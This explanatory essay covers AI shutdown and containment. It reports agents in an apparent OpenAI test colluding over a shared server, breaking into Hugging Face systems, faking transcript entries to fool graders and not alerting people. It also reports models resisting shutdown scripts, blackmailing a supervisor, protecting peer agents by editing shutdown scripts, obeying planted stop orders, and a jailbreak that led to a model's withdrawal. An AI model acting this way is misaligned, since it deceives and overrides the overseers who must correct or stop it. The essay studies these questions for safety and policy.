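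The most important correction concerns OpenAI's first post, which said its security team had discovered the activity internally. The alert behind this discovery came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off, and there had been earlier warnings. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic brought the server down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day the agents had found a new way to exchange messages.

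### Nesting and communication

People who worry about runaway agents often picture agents that start other agents. If each agent may start four others to a depth of five, one request yields

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

agents. A depth of two yields only 21. This is an illustration of how nesting multiplies, and its similarity to the 1,200 agents on the message board is a coincidence. OpenAI's researchers launched tens of thousands of agents directly, so a depth limit would not have prevented the attack. The incident turned on communication between agents that should have been separate.

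A toy calculation shows how much communication can matter. Suppose an attack requires three discoveries, and each agent has a 0.5% chance of making any one of them. If the agents work alone, a single agent has to make all three, but if they share what they find, the discoveries can come from different agents.

| Agents | Chance of success if they work alone | Chance of success if they share |
|---|---|---|
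| 50 | 1 in 160,000 | 1% |
| 1,200 | 1 in 6,700 | 99% |

The 0.5% figure is invented, and real discoveries are not independent, but the July attack worked somewhat like this. One agent found the credentials and the first weakness in Hugging Face's systems, and another was the first to run commands there.

The agents also formed a hierarchy without starting new agents. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to other agents. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. A depth limit applies only to agents that a parent starts, so it would not restrict any of this delegation.

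### What other limits would have changed

The researchers launched the agents on purpose, so a cap on the number of agents would have helped only if it applied to everything sharing the server. It would also have slowed the testing. Trying 898 tasks 20 times each takes about 18,000 runs. If each run lasted a day, running 50 at a time would take almost a year.

Many of the agents ran for several days, and the break-in came more than three days after the first ones started. A 24-hour limit would have ended those early runs, but OpenAI kept launching new agents, and the earlier agents' messages remained after their runs ended. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with a much larger budget, which became the coordinator. A time limit therefore also requires a way to clear whatever agents leave behind.

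Budget limits look more promising. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. But budgets also left agents that were about to run out with little to lose, and the coordinator had other agents recruit them for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks.

Another proposal is that permissions should shrink with each delegation. A travel agent program with €2,000 to spend and access to its user's email might give its hotel-booking agent €800 and no email access. This stops a sub-agent from gaining more power than its parent, but the July agents got their power from credentials they found and posted for everyone, not from a parent. Narrower permissions on OpenAI's own server would not have been enough either, because the minimum permissions needed to install software also let agents leave messages.

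Separating the agents would have changed the most. If each agent had had its own copy of the software server, they would have had no shared place on it to leave messages. OpenAI has since removed the server from this test environment and now requires high-risk code to run in isolated virtual machines with two independent layers of network controls. That should make a repeat much harder, though a few agents also exchanged files through outside services. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

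Someone also has to be willing to stop a run. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This rule may matter more than the improved monitoring, because on 27 June staff already had an alert and had found the message board, but they let the run continue.

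Monitoring also depends on records that agents cannot alter. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained faked entries, in which an agent had changed the recorded result of a command. Every faked entry they found was a small test meant to fool the grader, not people. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. These two statements are hard to reconcile unless those logs differ from the transcripts the researchers received.

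### What OpenAI's products allow

OpenAI's official collaboration tool lets a model start "a small number" of sub-agents, though the company's report gives no exact figure. OpenAI believes its models began to improvise message channels because training with this tool had taught them that collaborating is useful.

OpenAI also relies on instructions. Its coding agent, Codex, has a standing instruction to stay within bounds and an optional mode in which a second model reviews actions that need extra permissions. In preliminary tests after the incident, running ExploitGym with Codex's normal software and instructions cut attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the earlier rate. This is a large effect for such a simple measure. But if 1,000 agents would otherwise have attacked, up to ten still might, and one agent can post a working password for all the others to use.

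### The case against tight limits

The investigation of this incident shows that large groups of agents are useful. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take one person about 36 years. The researchers instead used large nested trees of sub-agents, which a depth limit of one would have ruled out, and finished the on-site work in six days. OpenAI provided the roughly $400,000 in computing credits they used.

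However, the sub-agents were not very reliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that the model had misled them. So the example supports allowing deep delegation for work that people can check afterwards more than it supports trusting the results.

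Users can also get around a cap by splitting work across requests. If a product allows 21 agents per request, 65 requests provide 1,365. A cap per customer would prevent this, but it would restrict a hospital group analysing a million scans as much as someone whose agents are out of control. A better rule might let customers raise the cap if they accept closer monitoring, since the danger depends more on what the agents can access than on how many there are.

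### Whether agents behave worse in teams

Of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

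The agents sometimes listened to each other's objections. One agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed this as social engineering, an attempt to manipulate a person, even though both had apparently accepted breaking into a company's servers. The first agent then dropped the idea.

The incident has no comparison group, and most agents reached the message board because they were already looking for ways to cheat. It therefore cannot show that being in a group made them behave worse, though their reasoning suggests that it may have. The researchers had AI classify the motives of 100 agents. Of these, 21 joined partly to help their peers, and 25 partly because another agent had assigned them the work or the group had divided it up. One possible explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves it to the others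 to act. Some of the few agents that considered alerting a human decided that it was not their task. Another agent saw a private key in the logs and called for urgent containment, but only on the message board. To test this explanation, researchers would have to give the same tasks to single agents and to teams.

The July agents talked a lot and had several coordinators, but no agent had the job of reporting trouble. Some also saw no way to reach a person. A company that sets up a team of agents could address both problems by giving one agent that job and a direct way to contact staff. This would not have worked at OpenAI in July, because nobody there knew that the agents had become a team.

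## Whether an AI system will let itself be switched off

Hugging Face stopped the July agents by cutting off their access, which worked whether or not they would have obeyed an order to stop. An operator can often do the same. As Perez points out, even if a model resists shutdown, its output has no effect until the surrounding software acts on it. But the operator can lose control of that software. The July agents gained administrator-level access to another company's machines, and an agent with such access to its own host could disable the program meant to stop it. The more an agent can do, the more its operator depends on how it responds to a stop order.

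### Why a machine might resist

Suppose a robot earns one point for delivering a cup of coffee and nothing for failing. There is a 5% chance that somebody will switch it off before it gets there. It could disable its switch first, but the delay would bring a 1% chance of failure. Disabling the switch therefore raises its chance of success from 95% to 99%, so a robot built to maximise its points will do it, even with no fear of death. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Staying on helps with so many goals that many researchers expect it to become a subgoal of capable systems, an idea known as instrumental convergence. When they write that a system "wants" or "prefers" something, they usually mean only that it acts as if it did.

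Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks this argument proves less than people think. The coffee robot has only one goal, but a system may have several, including respect for what people ask of it. His dog would rather eat what it finds on walks, but drops it when he tells it to. To support fears of human extinction, the argument would have to show that systems are likely to resist shutdown even when people urgently warn them of a catastrophe. This criticism is fair, but it assumes that developers can make a system care enough about people's wishes, and they cannot yet reliably check whether they have done so.

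### The Off-Switch Game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for a way to give a machine a reason not to disable its off switch. Their robot tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The three choices are then worth, on average:

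- **Acting at once:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- **Switching off:** 0
- **Deferring to a person who never errs:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, for a robot, deferring to a person who makes no mistakes is never worse than acting without asking or switching itself off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could either help or harm her. This is because she blocks the action exactly when it would harm her.

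People do make mistakes. If she errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

which beats acting only while e is below 0.4.

The limit becomes stricter as the robot becomes more confident. With the same payoffs, a robot that is at least 50% sure the action is good should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. If the robot is 99% sure, it should defer only if the person errs at most 1% of the time. If it has no doubt, it never defers to someone who makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a similar result, that a robot must be uncertain to keep its off switch when the human is fallible.

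A robot has more reason to defer to a person when the stakes are high. If the loss from a bad action were 500 instead of 10, a robot that is 99% sure should defer to a person who errs up to a third of the time. People also tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which strengthens the case for deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error this way in the second half of their paper.

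They do not want every machine to defer to everyone. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. Designers also cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then not know which actions are worth proposing. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a related result by Milli and colleagues: a robot that works out what an imperfect person wants can serve her better than one that follows her orders literally, so deference can leave even the person who holds the switch worse off.

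### When the robot stops asking

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that a little human error can be enough to stop an AI from deferring to people. An assistant program is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. It estimates that the value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so it is 90% sure she would like the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. Because the gain is so small, the program should book without asking if more than about 1.2% of such answers are misleading. Answers can mislead because the program mishears Alice, or because people sometimes lie about what they want, even to themselves.

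Neth also doubts that every AI system would value Alice's answer. A system whose decision rule gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer to avoid information that could mislead it. It can also be rational for a system to refuse even free information if it is unsure that it will process that information correctly.

The game was meant to have the robot learn human values by deferring to people, because designers cannot write those values down precisely. His most damaging point is that once people can send misleading signals, whether the robot defers depends on its initial beliefs about human values, and those beliefs may be just as hard to get right.

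An AI may avoid shutdown even when the human makes no mistakes. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, the AI has information that the human lacks, and the best strategy for both sometimes has the AI avoid shutdown. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the AI defer less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also mention that a robot that can learn about a person's wishes in other ways might disable its off switch, find out what she wants and only then decide whether to act.

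### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for a system that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems that suggest why such a system is hard to design.

An AI system that would rather not have its shutdown button pressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and one that would rather have it pressed will try to get somebody to do so. This assumes, among other things, that the system has consistent preferences, thinks at least one step ahead and does not mind tampering with the button as such.

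The second theorem shows that a system can rarely be indifferent between running for a short time and a long time, although such indifference might avoid both problems. For example, a system might look for facts and prefer finding more of them, from none to five, in both short and long runs. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long one, it must prefer four facts in the long run to three in the short one. It can be indifferent about at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one, so in at least 30 it has a reason to influence the button.

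The third theorem is that the more patient a system is, the more it will sacrifice to keep running. A useful system should be willing to give up finding 50 facts today to find 101 tomorrow. But such a system would also give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101.

Developers could train a system to dislike tampering with the button, which would violate one of the first theorem's assumptions. Thornley does not think this can give much assurance. A system trained not to block the button might still talk its operator out of pressing it, build a decoy or enlist another system to help. Its dislike of tampering might also be too weak to withstand an unusually tempting opportunity.

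Thorstad replies that a system that generally respects people's wishes would not need training against each trick separately. He makes a similar reply to Krakovna and Kramár (2023), who assume that a system is equally likely to acquire any goals that fit its training and conclude that, in some new situations, most of these goals would lead it to avoid shutdown. He writes that a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. He is probably right about this example, but his reply gives developers no way to find exceptions in advance.

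Thornley's own solution drops the assumption that the system can compare every pair of outcomes. The system would compare only runs of the same length, preferring five facts to four in a short run but having no preference between short runs and long ones. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained systems to behave this way in small grid worlds, where they collect coins and can press a button to postpone shutdown. The systems chose between short and long runs almost at random and collected nearly as many coins as possible in each.

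Thorstad objects that this wastes coins, because the system would postpone shutdown only about half the time even if doing so would bring a thousand more. In the grid world, this behavior is partly intended, since Thornley wants to avoid a system that postpones its shutdown whenever that earns more coins. The objection is stronger when the system's job requires it to stay on. A delivery robot with no preference about how long it runs might not recharge its battery.

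### Putting the stop command first

A simpler proposal ranks obeying a stop command above every other aim. Suppose a system loses 1,000 points for ignoring the command. It will still ignore it if doing so gains 1,001. If obedience instead has strict priority, as the first letter of a word does in alphabetical order, no gain is large enough, because the system uses its other aims only to choose between equally obedient options. Such utilities are called non-Archimedean, which means that no amount of a lesser good can add up to a greater one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) studies a version of the game in which every act has two parts, whether the system shuts down and what else it does.

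A system that strictly ranks obedience to future commands above everything else will behave strangely when it is uncertain whether those commands will reach it. Suppose a stop command has a 99.9999% chance of getting through, and the system could raise this very slightly by guarding the network cable all day. It would guard the cable and do no work. Designers could apply the ranking only to commands that have already arrived, but then the system would have no reason to keep the line open and might cut it.

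The ranking also gives great power to anyone who can forge a command, and it needs an exception for systems that would cause harm by stopping. Developers train a language model and give it instructions rather than writing such a ranking directly into it, and they have to test whether the model follows those instructions.

### Learning from interruptions

A system can also learn to avoid interruptions by trial and error, without reasoning about switches. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong) describes a robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 point for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person switches the robot off and carries it indoors. Carrying boxes therefore earns only 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner would rather have it fetch the boxes.

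Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's behaviour. They call a learner safely interruptible if repeated interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do. Whether they do depends on how the robot learns. With Q-learning, a common method, the robot values each step by the best action it could take next, even if it is forced to take a different one. It therefore learns as if nobody would interrupt it again. With another method, Sarsa, it values each step by the action it actually takes next, so forced actions distort what it learns unless designers modify the method.

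Safe interruptibility also protects against some kinds of sabotage. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a hypothetical malicious driver who interferes with another person's self-driving car so that it learns to drive dangerously. A safely interruptible car would still learn to drive properly.

The result applies less to today's language models. Developers mostly use policy-gradient methods for reinforcement learning on these models, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes those methods as not safely interruptible without changes. The guarantee also holds only in the long run, for learners that keep trying every action. A language model can also learn about off switches from its training text, even if no one has ever interrupted it.

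### What the tests found

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2025 and revised it in 2026. As Thorstad describes it, they gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model was told that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it answered further problems anyway. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

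An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over all others, its rate fell to 2%. This comes close to testing the ranking proposal, and stating the ranking in words nearly worked. However, Perez notes that most models resisted more when the researchers moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. One would expect instructions there to carry more weight.

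*Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (Knecht, Schaller, Summerfield and Hagendorff, September 2026) tested whether an agent would interfere when another agent faced shutdown. According to Financial Express, agents from 17 models did so in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% in control experiments. They interfered more when the shutdown was harder to reverse and when more agents took part. Telling them not to interfere reduced interference but did not eliminate it. A Bulgarian news report, *ИИ иска право на самозащита*, adds that agents tried to change shutdown scripts or delete important files, and that some discussed how to hide this.

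These situations were staged, so neither percentage estimates how often agents resist at work. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary use by inserting stop orders into records of programming work. It tested seven models on 150 tasks or recorded sessions, inserting six kinds of order at ten points in each, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from a trusted operator, and they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks.

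The researchers also ran a smaller test without signatures. In another test, they hid a stop order in a file or search result that the model read while working. Obeying a hidden order is a mistake because anyone could have planted it. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

| Model | Did not comply, signature available | Did not comply, no signature | Obeyed a planted order |
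|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, a model that readily obeys its operator also tends to obey strangers. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a real order but obeyed most of the planted ones, while Fable 5 did nearly the reverse. Signatures seem to help a great deal, but the models in those tests also received explicit instructions on how to stop and a reminder to check, which may explain part of the improvement.

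Even a low rate of non-compliance matters to a company with many agents. If it sent a stop order to 10,000 of them and 3.6% did not comply, 360 would keep working. The company might not notice, because on the two sets of benchmark tasks most of the models that failed to comply continued the task without refusing. An operator therefore has to check that an agent has stopped, even if it hasn't objected.

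### Self-preservation or confused instructions

The models in Schlatter's experiment were told to solve problems and warned that a script would interrupt them. A model may have bypassed the script to complete its task. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this explanation in 2025. As Thorstad reports, resistance disappeared in three leading models when the researchers explained exactly how to comply. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a drive to survive.

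In a follow-up by Palisade Research, the group behind Schlatter's experiment, models resisted shutdown more often when told that they would "never run again", according to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn*. Some also resisted after the researchers had clarified the instructions. The two groups used different wording, so their differing results could both be correct, but neither firmly supports a claim about motives.

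The reasons models gave in the ShutdownMod tests mostly fit the less dramatic explanation. On Terminal-Bench 2, 39% of the non-compliant responses described the order as suspicious and 22% put the task first. When a budget warning ended with an order to stop, Kimi K3 treated the warning as a reason to finish quickly. Doubts about who sent the order cannot explain every case, because in the recorded developer sessions about 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid. A model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its behaviour.

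Confused instructions explain other results less well. In a test Thorstad describes, Claude 4 was given fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found earlier in 2026 that all the models it tested sometimes protected other agents, for example by changing system settings or introducing errors into their answers. Self-preservation in the ordinary sense doesn't explain this behavior either. The researchers suggested to Fortune that models may be imitating how people protect one another in the training text, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

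*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) states that a model that chooses to keep running in a test has not shown that it has a motive to survive. An agent that keeps deleting a database after a stop order does the same damage whatever its reason, so the cause matters to an operator mainly because it determines the remedy. Clearer orders and signatures should fix confusion, but would do less about a learned habit of protecting other agents.

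### The case for accepting a stop, and the case against

The main argument for interruptibility is that nobody can yet verify a system's values. Suppose people are 95% sure that a system's values are good. If it accepts shutdown, they may stop a good system by mistake, which would do 10 units of harm. If it resists, there is a 5% chance that they cannot stop a bad one, which would do 1,000 units. Accepting shutdown therefore causes an expected harm of at most 9.5 units and avoids an expected harm of 50. A system with good values could also conclude that it should accept shutdown, because it would know that people cannot tell it apart from a bad one.

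This argument is provisional, because with these numbers it stops holding once the chance of bad values falls below about 1%. But somebody has to establish that the chance is that low, and the system's own assurance is weak evidence, since a deceptive system would give the same one.

Whether an obedient system does good or harm depends on who controls the switch. Thornley sets this problem aside by assuming that all humans want the same things, and admits in a footnote that the assumption is false. A thief who steals a model, a careless employee or a government could misuse the power to stop it. This objection is much stronger against a system that obeys every order than against one that only accepts shutdown. If a system always accepts shutdown but can refuse other orders, a blackmailer can switch it off but cannot make it write his letters. Losing the system's help can still be serious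 for people who rely on it, so the power to stop it needs its own rules.

Stopping an AI system might also wrong it, if it has interests. Thornley mentions this as an ethical issue for shutdown buttons and cites work by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, among others. Nobody knows whether any current system has interests that count morally. If one did, a pause would presumably wrong it less than permanent deletion. A developer that keeps a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can restart the model later. Keeping a copy costs little compared with training, and it might also reduce resistance to shutdown, since agents were found to interfere more with irreversible shutdowns.

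A harder version of the objection concerns training. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza have argued that it would be wrong to create an AI with human-like moral status and make it too deferential to value its own interests. If they are right, a system might accept shutdown without complaint only because it was trained to. That would be a reason to avoid building such systems until people understand them better, but it would not make it safer to build one that refuses to stop.

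### What the developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution describes the character and behaviour the company wants from Claude. The January 2026 version asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, and to put this above its own ethical judgement because people cannot yet check that judgement. Claude may object, and may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it may not resist shutdown by lying, sabotage or escape. If someone steals the model, or Anthropic itself commits extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping but still not resist shutdown. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude might have interests, and has promised to preserve the weights of models it has released, with rare exceptions.

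OpenAI's Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026, starts from faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models should serve what people value and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what that is, within firm boundaries and subject to human oversight. This resembles the reasoning in the Off-Switch Game, where an order to stop is evidence of what a person wants. In the game, though, a robot that is confident enough overrides a fallible person, so the Model Spec has to rely on its requirement of human oversight to keep a system interruptible when uncertainty is not enough.

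Microsoft's draft code of conduct comes closest to a strict ranking. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft places human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task if the only alternative is to work around the rules. These requirements address the most common fault in the ShutdownMod tests, which was that models kept working on a task after an order to stop. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published it in September, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

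## The government order that withdrew two Claude models in June 2026

Even if a model always accepts shutdown, somebody has to decide who may order a shutdown. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's newest models, and users everywhere lost access to them.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

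At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a government licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. It could not check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its older models stayed available.

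The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases.

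### What the letter left out

Lutnick's letter cited an "unacceptable risk" that someone would use the models for military intelligence. It did not mention hacking or Amazon, or specify the military uses. The government never published the letter, which became public only because Bloomberg printed it on 16 June.

Anthropic says officials described the jailbreak to it only verbally. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company objected that the technique was narrow, that the flaws it revealed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent process set out in law. In later tests, every model the company tried could reproduce the exploit,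 including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

The government's side comes mainly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports Sacks's claims that the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work, that officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that they turned to export controls only when the company refused. Anthropic's statement mentions no such request. The company's test results are the best evidence available on how serious the jailbreak was, but it chose and ran the tests itself.

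### An export rule used as an off switch

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it now needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has regularly used such notices to restrict sales of chip technology to China, but had never issued one this broad.

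It is doubtful that the rule covers chatbots. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Fable users see only the model's answers, not the controlled technology, meaning its weights or source code. The government could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on those answers. The essay calls this argument weak because the same rule exempts compiled software, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

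Rozenshtein considers the legal theory at least plausible, since an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. But he points out that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been needed if existing law already covered such access.

None of this delayed the stop. The letter threatened criminal penalties, so Anthropic obeyed and then negotiated. Legion LegalTech, an American customer, sued on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. No court appears to have ruled on whether the order was lawful.

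The order was also poorly matched to the danger. If Fable 5 could help hackers, an American criminal was as dangerous as a foreign one, yet the letter did not restrict Americans. It also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom might have helped fix the fault. An order to block hacking requests from everyone would have been narrower and probably safer. Rasser (2026) complains in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has no such proportionate remedies.

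Users lost less than they might have, because Fable 5 was three days old and they could go back to older models. Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. The new classifier also has a lasting drawback, since it flags harmless coding requests more often and passes them to a weaker model.

A private agreement ended the withdrawal. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* that Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke those promises or circumstances changed. According to Perez, the models returned in stages that depended on evidence, a feature that most rules on stopping AI neglect. But the government had not published conditions for the return, so another company could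 not learn from the case what it would have to fix.

### How much evidence is enough

An official who waits for proof may act too late. Suppose stopping a model deprives users of 1 unit of benefit a day and, if the danger is real, prevents 50 units of harm a day. Stopping it is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the danger is real exceeds 2%.

If attackers could do 90% of the same damage with other models, the stop would prevent only 5 units a day, and the chance would have to exceed 20%. Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) therefore calls for a demonstration that a capability is not already available in open or foreign models before the government restricts an American one. That requirement is too strict for the first few hours of an emergency, but it is a reasonable condition for keeping an order in force. The comparison need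 not take long, since Anthropic's statement on the day of the order already included one.

Officials would also need a common measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first criterion. A government could use such a scale to publish a threshold for halting a model, but it should set the threshold itself because the companies drafting the scale sell the models that could be halted.

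### Depending on a foreign switch

Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but British users lost the model along with everyone else. Key (2026), in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, writes that disruption was minimal because the model was so new, and asks readers to imagine losing a system that banks and public services rely on every day.

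Stan (2026) reports in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* that the British government lobbied for an exemption and that Washington gave it "zero chance". But the prime minister's spokesman told Politico that the government had made no such request, according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026).

At the G7 summit that week, French President Macron warned that if the United States could cut off access overnight, it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them. In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether reliance on American technology in health, education and security had become a critical vulnerability. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that the minister did not answer directly, but said Britain should build strengths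 that other countries cannot do without. Earlier in June, the EU had proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, partly so that access to important AI would not depend on a foreign state's discretion.

Customers can already download Chinese models and run them on their own machines. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* says that Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in mid-2026. It adds that they carry their own legal and security risks. A hospital that runs a downloaded model can keep using it after a sudden order from Washington, but nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous. If governments use stop orders carelessly, they will push users towards downloaded models.

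Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) compares this with the 1990s, when American export controls failed to stop strong encryption from spreading because free versions were available everywhere. The parallel is imperfect because the most capable models usually need a data centre to run, and their makers can cut off access.

### Two stops with clearer rules

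Aviation shows how a stop can work when the rules are public. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Three days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft, citing satellite data and wreckage that suggested a link between the crashes. The law lets the FAA issue such an order without notice but requires it to begin a proceeding on the emergency immediately.

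The FAA then worked out what Boeing had to correct. It published a draft list for public comment in August 2020 and lifted the grounding that November. Before an aircraft could fly again, its operator had to install new flight-control software, separate certain wires, test the sensors and make a test flight. Pilots also needed new training. The grounding lasted 20 months, but the conditions for ending it were public.

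The case also shows the danger of waiting. After the first crash, the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

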